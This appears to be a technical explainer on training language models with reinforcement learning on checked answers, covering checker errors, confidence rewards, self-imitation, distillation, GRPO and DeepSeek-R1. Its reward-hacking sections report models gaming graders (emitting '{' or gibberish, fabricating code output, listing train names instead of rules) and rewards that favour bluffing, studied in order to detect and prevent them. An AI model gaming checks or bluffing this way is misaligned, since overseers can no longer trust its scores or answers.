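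Some very hard problems may be worth keeping. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) distinguishes pass@1, the chance that one sample is right, from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. Training only on hard problems did little for pass@1, and long training lowered it because the model forgot easier problems. But pass@128 rose steadily on problems that the base model had never solved. A filter chosen to maximize pass@1 may therefore remove problems that would expand the range of problems the model can solve.

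### Right answers that checkers reject

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics training sets. They used GPT-4o's judgements as the reference, after confirming that these agreed closely with people's. When the checkers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder sets. On general science questions, they rejected over 40% of the correct answers. For example, a rule for numbers may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". The problem gets worse as models improve, because stronger models solve more of the questions whose answers are complicated to write.

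Xin measured such errors without a judge by rewriting 4,990 stored answers in ways that keep their meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop, and running the results through four checkers. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. With the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, which should be easy to fix.

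*TinyV* (2025) examined real model answers and found a different main cause of correct answers being rejected: ordinary words in the answer or the stored solution. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers in the *TinyV* audit were correct. Some of Xin's rewrites are more common than others in real answers, so the *TinyV* figures are a better guide to how much reward is lost in training.

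### Wrong solutions that checkers accept

Cancelling errors, as in 1400 + 292 = 1692, are one way for bad reasoning to earn the full reward. Another is a wrong method that happens to work. A model could simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. Luck is more common when there are few possible answers, since a random guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time. (The section on choosing between final-answer and step rewards considers how often right answers hide wrong steps.)

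Some wrong answers pass because the comparison is too loose. The combined checker in Xin's study allows a difference of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, a pattern that an average error rate would not show.

Weak tests have a similar effect on code. If every test list for the "largest number" task is in ascending order, a program that returns the last item passes every test. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. For 28.5% of the tasks the audit sampled, repeated attempts yielded a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

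### What these errors do to training

Suppose a checker makes random errors, accepting a fraction FP of wrong answers and rejecting a fraction FN of right ones. On average, a wrong answer then earns FP and a right one earns 1 − FN. Subtracting the group average removes what the two have in common, and the remaining difference is

J = 1 − FP − FN

If J is positive, training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. A checker that rejects 14% of right answers and accepts almost no wrong ones has a J of about 0.86. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, so J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a higher J of 0.4, with 30% reversed. Models evidently differ in how much noise they can tolerate, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used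 a Qwen model.

Real checkers usually make consistent mistakes, which a model can learn to avoid or exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums of decimals with an accurate checker, then added one flaw at a time. When the checker rejected right answers that contained a common formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and ended up almost as accurate as before. Even rejecting every answer in English only delayed learning. A Qwen model switched to Chinese, while an OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

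Flaws that accepted wrong answers did more harm. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the accurate checker, 64.3% when any answer containing "Certainly" earned the reward, and 0.6% when the word was "python". "Certainly" usually came before normal working, so the reward still favoured some correct reasoning. With "python", the model learned to write code and make up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depends on how often the rewarded behaviour initially occurs and whether it tends to accompany right answers. The checker's initial error rate predicts the damage poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer gave worse results than accepting them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first.

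Naturally weak tests can do much less damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model twice on the same 250 tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with about 105 extra tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two trained models differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. An audit of 2,821 suspicious rewards found that about 48% had gone to wrong programs. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, and their share did not grow over 400 training steps. This suggests that training did not teach the model to look for gaps in the tests, though a larger model or a longer run might behave differently.

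Zhang also found a low-compute way to locate the weak tests before training. The method samples 16 programs per task and counts those that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. Tasks with higher counts tended to produce more false rewards later, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of improving the solutions. Huang and colleagues documented a case that began when they tried to recover correct answers that their rule-based checker had rejected. They added a small language model as a grader, which compared each rejected answer with the stored one. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the grader, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone. The grader increased training time by 25.7%.

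They then trained the grader to judge answers. On a fixed test, its precision rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%. Yet the model trained with this better grader averaged only 55.6% at its best. After about 450 training steps, the reward jumped and accuracy then collapsed, because the model had begun to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, both of which the grader accepted.

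At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the model's answers to 1,000 training questions. The clearest sign of the problem was that GPT-4o's scores matched the training reward until about step 450, then fell steeply while the reward stayed high. Another sign is a sudden rise in reward without a matching rise in benchmark scores, and reading a few of the answers would have confirmed the problem. A second judge can also be fooled, even when it is stronger, as Gupta and Joshi found in some training runs.

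Huang and colleagues solved the problem in this setting by switching to xVerify, a grader that gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose steadily to 21.7%. They suggest that misleading answers can more easily influence the verdict when a grader writes out its reasoning.

Another repair is to train the grader on known tricks. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, this prevented all eight collapses caused by false acceptances, but a new search still found tricks that fooled the improved graders 8.75–31% of the time. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes attacking the checker with unusual inputs before training starts. Occasionally using an accurate checker also helps. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using it every ten steps was enough when a flaw only limited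 accuracy, but preventing collapse required using it every two steps.

Rule-based checkers can be reward-hacked too. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "it carries a red car". The checker only tested whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passed. They added a second check with the trains renamed, which a real rule still passes but a list of names fails. They then trained one copy of a model with the original checker as the reward and another with the second check. The gap between scores on the two checks kept growing for the first copy and stayed near zero for the second.

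Some advanced models exploit scoring programs far more often than others. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 models on tool-use tasks, in which exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Tightening the scoring programs cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing the task success rate.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Even a perfect checker can reward a model for bluffing. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Pretraining already causes errors, and Kalai and colleagues use this scoring incentive to explain why confident errors survive later training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers as either right or wrong.

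They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is greater than t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering with confidence p is then p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected scores for a model that is 20% confident.

| Points for a wrong answer | Confidence needed (t) | Expected score for answering | Score for "I don't know" |
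|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 20% | 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 50% | 0.2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 | 0 |
| −9 | 90% | 0.2 − 0.8 × 9 = −7 | 0 |

The same incentive exists during training. Under right-or-wrong rewards, an "I don't know" response gets the same 0 as a wrong answer, so GRPO makes it less likely whenever another sample in the group is right. A penalty for wrong answers changes this only if the model sometimes abstains. When every sample in the group gives an answer, rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation.

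### Rewards for stated confidence

Damani and colleagues (2025) had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, give the reward as

r = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, known as the Brier score, penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence. For a model whose answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating its true confidence.

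When a model is 20% confident in a guess, marking it "20%" gives an expected reward of 0.04, while marking it "100%" gives −0.6. The guess marked "20%" still has a slightly higher expected reward than giving no answer with zero confidence, which scores 0, but the reader can see that it is a guess. The stated confidence can only be as reliable as the checker. If an answer is right 90% of the time and the checker wrongly rejects 14% of right answers, training pushes the stated confidence towards 77%.

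Puri and colleagues extended the reward to cover several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical diagnoses, on questions with some of the necessary text removed, and on short programming tasks. The table shows how often one selected answer was right. For a list, the selected answer is the first one.

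| Reward used in training | Diagnosis | Missing text | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, one answer | 50% | 19% | 29% |
| Correctness and confidence, one answer | 55% | 17% | 27% |
| Correctness and confidence, several answers | 43% | 19% | 48% |

Adding confidence to the single-answer reward changed accuracy by at most five points in either direction. Training for several answers lowered the accuracy of the first diagnosis, but the lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 in the same number of separate samples from the single-answer model. The lists also used 510 tokens, compared with 1,378 for the separate samples. Puri and colleagues report that confidence in the list as a whole was better calibrated than with single-answer training.

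## Starting with imitation: worked solutions, filtered samples and distillation

Imitation training uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but applies it to worked solutions that developers have chosen. These can come from people, the model itself or a stronger model.

Human-written solutions are expensive and often leave out what a model most needs to learn. A person who writes "47 × 36 = 1692" may have worked out the partial products and checked the result without writing down either step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that people's solutions often omit explicit checking and reflection, and that imitating them may limit a model. The company DeepSeek therefore trained a first model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

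DeepSeek began training R1 with imitation. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept readable ones with correct answers, and had a language model rewrite them in a more natural style, with people checking the results. After training on a few thousand of these, the base model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero (71.7% against 46.6% on the IFEval benchmark) but solved only 59.0% of AIME problems. DeepSeek attributes the low AIME score to the small size of the dataset. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%.

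### Imitating the model's own correct solutions

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model produce most of its own training text. Their method needs a set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples. It repeats these steps:

1. Put the worked examples in the prompt and have the model write a solution to each training question.
2. Keep the solutions whose final answer is right.
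3. For each question the model got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and let the model try again. If it now reaches that answer, keep the solution but delete the hint from the training text.
4. Train the original pretrained model on all the kept solutions with the next-token loss.
5. Return to step 1 with the newly trained model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

Each round restarts training from the original model to avoid overfitting. Many developers use a simpler version without hints, called rejection sampling fine-tuning. They sample many solutions, keep the correct ones and train on those (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Expert iteration is an older name for loops that search for good solutions and then imitate them.

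Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. After 16 rounds, the model reached 89.5% accuracy on sums of numbers with one to five digits, compared with 76.3% when trained on 10,000 sums without written steps. Hints helped a lot early on, raising accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32% after one round. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy was 60.0% after training on the answers alone, 68.8% after the loop without hints, and 72.5% after the loop with hints. On school word problems, the loop reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for training on the answers alone. Hints hardly helped there because they yielded usable solutions for just 0.5% of the training questions.

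The loop cannot start if the model almost never succeeds. With GPT-2, an older and smaller model, it failed to start even on sums. The filter also keeps bad reasoning that ends in the right answer. In the multiple-choice task, some of the kept solutions merely asserted that the chosen option had the property the question asked for. When Zelikman and colleagues made sampling more random to find more correct answers, more of those answers came from wrong reasoning. On sums, this eventually made the written steps meaningless, and progress stopped.

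### The link to reinforcement learning

Filtering and imitating is closely related to maximising expected reward. For one question, the expected reward is a sum over all possible solutions:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(x, y)

The reward does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities change when training moves the parameters. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇ log π_θ = ∇π_θ / π_θ, so we can replace ∇π_θ with π_θ ∇ log π_θ. The sum then becomes an average over the model's own samples:

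∇J(θ) = E[r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)], with y sampled from π_θ(· | x)

The log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which is the next-token loss with the sign reversed. A sample with r = 1 therefore contributes the same update that imitation would make on it, and a sample with r = 0 contributes nothing.

Let p be the probability that the model solves the question. A fraction p of the samples contribute, so

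∇J(θ) = p × E[∇ log π_θ(y | x), given that y is correct]

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the expected value on the right is the gradient of log p. Imitating a fixed number of the model's correct solutions per question therefore increases log p, while expected-reward training increases p. STaR only approximates either method, because it generates a single solution per question with little randomness, then takes many training steps on the same text while the model changes.

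### What happens on hard problems

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, with scores s and u. Softmax gives the right answer the probability p = e^s / (e^s + e^u). Increasing s by a small amount increases log p by (1 − p) times that amount and p by p(1 − p) times that amount.

| Chance of the right answer (p) | Gradient under imitation, 1 − p | Gradient under expected reward, p(1 − p) |
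|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

The two are nearly equal when the model usually succeeds, but at p = 0.01 the imitation gradient is 100 times larger. If training follows each gradient in small steps, getting from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as long with expected reward. (GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which puts its gradient in between, at about 0.1 for p = 0.01.)

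*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a question is close to zero whenever the rewards for the model's answers barely vary, even if those answers are nearly always wrong. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the update for the whole batch together, so questions with larger gradients still dominate it.

A model can learn a lot from imitating one correct solution to a hard problem. A person or a stronger model can supply that solution. Otherwise, the model has to find one by sampling. If each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of eight rarely contains a correct solution, but 100 samples have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

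*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* makes better use of these rare successes by changing how the update is averaged. Ordinary expected-reward training adds up the gradients of the correct samples and divides by the total number of samples, while the new method divides by the number of correct ones. In the two-answer example with p = 0.01, the new method's average gradient is 0.076 with eight samples and 0.63 with 100. The ordinary gradient averages 0.0099 for any number of samples. The new method beat GRPO on every model and task tested, and was up to 20 times more efficient when a perfect checker could pick the right answer from many samples.

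Putting more weight on hard problems also makes checker errors more harmful. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong solutions, about half of the accepted solutions will be wrong on a question that the model solves 1% of the time. A method that averages over accepted solutions trains the model to imitate the wrong ones as strongly as the correct ones.

### Copying a stronger model

Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher, usually a larger one. DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with R1 and used them to train smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with the next-token loss and no reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps.

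| Benchmark | 32B model, reinforcement learning | 32B model, distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger model without this kind of training. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the models began to repeat themselves as their solutions got longer. Reinforcement learning can still help small models. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3% with it, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%.

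The results fit the two-answer example, because a teacher's solutions give a student a strong signal on problems it almost never solves. But the comparison leaves out the cost of first training R1, the teacher. DeepSeek concludes that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "small model learnability gap", in which small student models learn more from a weaker teacher's shorter solutions than from a leading model's long chains of thought.

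### On-policy distillation

A student that copies finished solutions never practises recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the teacher score the student's own tokens. The loss is

L(θ) = E[Σ_t (log π_θ(y_t | x, y_before_t) − log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_before_t))], with y sampled from π_θ(· | x)

This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero when the two are identical. In Thinking Machines Lab's implementation, the teacher processes each of the student's solutions in a single pass, without generating any text. The program then sets each token's advantage to the negative of that token's term, ignoring the terms of later tokens. The method needs no answer key and can train the student on unfinished solutions.

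Suppose that after "47 × 6 =" the student gives 272 a probability of 0.7 and 282 a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.99. If the student writes 272, the penalty is log(0.7 / 0.01), or 4.25. If it writes 282, the penalty is log(0.3 / 0.99), or −1.19, which acts as a reward.

The teacher can score only what the student writes, so it cannot directly reinforce a method the student never uses. Developers therefore usually begin by training the student to copy the teacher's text. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this order for small models, which first imitate teachers' answers to acquire basic reasoning abilities and then train on their own answers, scored by the teacher.

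*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the second phase, on-policy distillation, with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0% with reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% with distillation.

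Part of that advantage comes from having a stronger teacher. Thinking Machines Lab controlled for this by training a model with reinforcement learning and then using it to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 training steps, where reinforcement learning had taken 70, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and that teaching the strategy to another model takes far less.

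### DeepSeek-V4: separate specialists, then one model

DeepSeek organised the training of its V4 models around this difference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two stages of training after pretraining. In the first, DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each area, such as mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. Each specialist first imitates high-quality solutions from its area, then trains with GRPO using rewards suited to that area. DeepSeek also trains separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, using different length penalties and context limits.

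In the second stage, a single student learns from more than ten of these specialists by on-policy distillation. Its loss is a weighted sum:

L(θ) = Σ_i w_i × KL(π_θ ‖ π_i)

where π_i is specialist i and w_i is its weight. The aim is for the student to follow the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems and the coding specialist on programs. This stage replaced one in which DeepSeek's previous model had trained on a mixture of tasks with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports that it largely avoids the loss of performance that often comes from mixed training or from merging the specialists' parameters directly.

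DeepSeek also changed the loss to average over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the student's probabilities. Scoring only the token that the student wrote gives a noisy estimate, which often made training unstable. In the example above, that penalty is either 4.25 or −1.19, depending on which token the student draws, whereas the weighted average is always 0.7 × 4.25 − 0.3 × 1.19 = 2.62. Storing a teacher's probabilities for more than 100,000 possible tokens at every position would take too much space, so DeepSeek saves the teacher's last internal state at each position and recomputes the probabilities when needed.

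Other developers merge specialists in similar ways. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. MiMo-V2-Flash's training can combine the teachers' token scores with final-answer rewards.

### Where copying falls short

Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which student models learned a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its factual accuracy. The lab also found that training Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers made it worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. This is likely because any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's real distribution, so each update shifts the model a little and the remaining answers match it less and less. Loops like STaR could drift in the same way, since they also take many steps on a fixed set of samples.

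On-policy distillation did better in a related test. Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score had fallen from 85% to 79% after the model was trained on a company's documents. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

A student can match its teacher on the training tasks without acquiring all of the teacher's ability. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, first tested this with a tiny model pretrained on problems needing 2 to 10 operations. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, then distilled it into a copy of the original model. The student gained 93–96% of the teacher's improvement on problems of those lengths, but only 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17 operations.

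Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on three sets of mathematics problems. The distilled students reached 97.1% of their teachers' scores on benchmarks close to the training problems. On harder competition problems, the students scored 8.56 points below the model they had started from, and the teachers had lost even more, 11.43 points. Some loss was to be expected, because the harder group was made up of benchmarks on which at least one teacher had clearly declined. But the students also lost 2.96 points on this group when the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which is generally stronger than Qwen3-8B and had not had this narrow training.

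With several teachers, distillation lost 11.18 points on mixed tasks, compared with 15.73 for reinforcement learning, which supports DeepSeek's choice. But students could not always combine skills they had learned separately. A student trained by one teacher on coding and by another on long documents improved at both, but was no better than its starting model at coding tasks that involved long documents. Across three such combinations, students scored 18–24% below the best teacher.

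Combining a stronger teacher with a broader set of training problems eliminated the losses on harder problems. Wang and colleagues also tried replay, which adds training to preserve the original model's behaviour. Compared with ordinary distillation, replay improved scores on five of eight benchmarks outside the training range but slightly reduced performance on the training tasks.

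## Running reinforcement learning on checked answers

Distillation needs a teacher that can already solve the problems, and developers can train that teacher using reinforcement learning with a checker, which needs only questions with known answers. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual method, GRPO, as a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that takes less compute. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished solution. GRPO drops this network and instead uses the average reward of a group of solutions to the same question.

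With GRPO, Shao and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The training questions were all in English, but accuracy on a Chinese test also rose, from 84.6% to 88.8%. In a comparison in *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO did much worse than GRPO when run with PPO's default settings but nearly matched it after careful tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that predicting the reward from a partial solution is hard when the model may later revise what it wrote.

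### One update, step by step

Write y_i for the i-th solution in a group, T_i for its length in tokens and y_i,t for its token at position t. One round of GRPO has four steps:

1. For a question x, the model samples a group of G solutions. The program records the probability of every token. This version of the model is π_old.
2. A checker gives each solution a reward r_i.
3. The program turns the rewards into advantages: A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
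4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with positive advantages and lowers it in solutions with negative ones.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to 47 × 36 and two of them reach the correct answer, 1692. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the other six gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

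Every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If one of the six failures contains the slip "47 × 6 = 272", its correct step "47 × 30 = 1410" also gets −0.58. If all eight solutions include that step, its advantages cancel out, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 up to rounding. If the two successes and only three of the failures include it, they add up to +1.73. But if both successes use another method, such as 50 × 36 − 3 × 36, training makes the correct step less likely.

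Step 4 maximises

J(θ) = (1/G) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t [min(ρ_i,t A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i,t]

- ρ_i,t is the token's current probability divided by its probability under π_old. At the start it is 1, and the slope of the first term is the policy-gradient update from the previous section, with the advantage in place of the reward.
- clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. A common value for ε is 0.2.
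- D_i,t measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model π_ref, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

Clipping matters because developers usually make several updates from one round of sampling, and each update changes the model. Suppose 282 had a probability of 0.3 when the model wrote a correct solution. Once training has raised that probability to 0.36, this solution no longer raises it further. If 272 had a probability of 0.6 in a failed solution, that solution stops lowering it at 0.48. Because the formula takes a minimum, a solution can still reverse a change in the wrong direction. If other updates have lowered the probability of 282 to 0.2, the correct solution can still raise it.

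Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026) show why the limit is needed in *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. For each token, the exact change in expected reward depends on the product of the ratios of all later tokens, which PPO and GRPO treat as 1. The error grows at most in proportion to T²δ², where δ is the largest distance between the old and new next-token distributions, so the approximation is good only while the model stays close to π_old. Using the exact product would be unstable in long solutions. If each of 500 later tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 145, and a few such solutions would dominate the update.

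The penalty for drifting is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model and the reference:

D_i,t = π_ref / π_θ − log(π_ref / π_θ) − 1

with both probabilities taken at the token y_i,t. If a token has become twice as likely as under the reference model, D is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so the penalty for that token is about 0.0002, which is tiny next to advantages of around 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

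Many developers now leave the penalty out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain that the penalty comes from training on human preferences, where it keeps the model close to text that the learned grader scores accurately. A rule-based checker does not have this limitation, and dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation that the reference model would use.

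### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. There was no imitation stage. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward for the right answer and a format reward for using the tags, with equal weight. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. (A later section covers DeepSeek's reasons for not using trained graders.)

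Each training step used 32 questions with 16 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps. To save time, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 solutions at once and split them into 16 batches, with one update per batch. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, which DeepSeek estimates cost $202,000, excluding pretraining.

Pass@1 on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and accuracy with majority voting reached 86.7%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on easier levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

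The solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly reconsidered its own steps and tried other approaches. DeepSeek counted ten words associated with rechecking, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found them five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model learns different kinds of reflection at different stages. But DeepSeek also raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200, and accuracy and solution length both jumped at that point, so part of the late spike may be due to the higher limit.

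DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes rechecked its work before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave it 500 MATH questions and found a fair number of solutions with phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero rechecked more often than the base model, but its solutions with rechecking were not necessarily more accurate. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw almost no rechecking early in training Qwen2.5-32B, another base model, but clear examples later. In one, the model calculated that 54.75 residents of a town owned all four of the listed items, wrote that the number had to be whole, and started again with a different method. Reinforcement learning seems to make rechecking more common, and a later section discusses whether it also adds new abilities.

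R1-Zero probably mixed English and Chinese because its base model had learned mainly from text in those two languages. The checker scored only the answer and the tags, so nothing discouraged the mixing.

### The added stages of R1

R1 began with the small imitation stage described in the previous section. DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

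Next, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it by imitation on about 600,000 correct reasoning solutions from the first reinforcement learning stage and 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other tasks. A second reinforcement learning stage of 1,700 steps combined checked problems with general requests. Trained graders scored responses to the general requests for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 steps. When DeepSeek used the helpfulness grader for longer, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

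| Benchmark | R1-Zero | First imitation | First reinforcement learning | Second imitation | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

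The finished R1 was far better at programming contests and general requests, but R1-Zero still scored higher on two of the four benchmarks. R1's first reinforcement learning stage kept the lower length limit of 32,768 tokens, which may partly explain the difference.

R1 was the published reference point of 2025, and most researchers since have described their methods as changes to this recipe. Many systems drop the reference model, widen the clipping range or filter the groups, for reasons given below. R1 could not use tools, and DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. Later training covers both tool use and software engineering. DeepSeek replaced the mixed final stage with distillation in its V4 models. The program that samples solutions and the one that trains on them can compute different probabilities for the same token,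 which Yoon and colleagues describe as a growing concern. Several newer methods leave out the few tokens where the difference is large.

### Why wrong calculations survive

A group with only correct solutions has no effect on training. Suppose a model makes a certain error in 1% of its solutions to a question. About 15% of groups of 16 solutions (1 − 0.99^16) will then contain the error, and the other 85% will do nothing to correct it.

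When the error does appear, usually in one solution, that solution gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get +0.26 each. The large negative advantage applies to every token of the failed solution, not only the wrong one. As the error becomes rarer, training has fewer chances to correct it. At a rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups contain it. Training can make the error very rare, but softmax never lets its probability reach zero.

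Training can even make some wrong calculations more likely. Suppose a model writes "47 × 6 = 272", rechecks the step, corrects it to 282 and ends with 1692. The solution earns the full reward, so in the group of eight above, the token 272 gets the same +1.73 as the correction. Final-answer rewards can therefore teach a model to catch its mistakes without teaching it to avoid them. They also reinforce errors that cancel out or have no effect on the answer.

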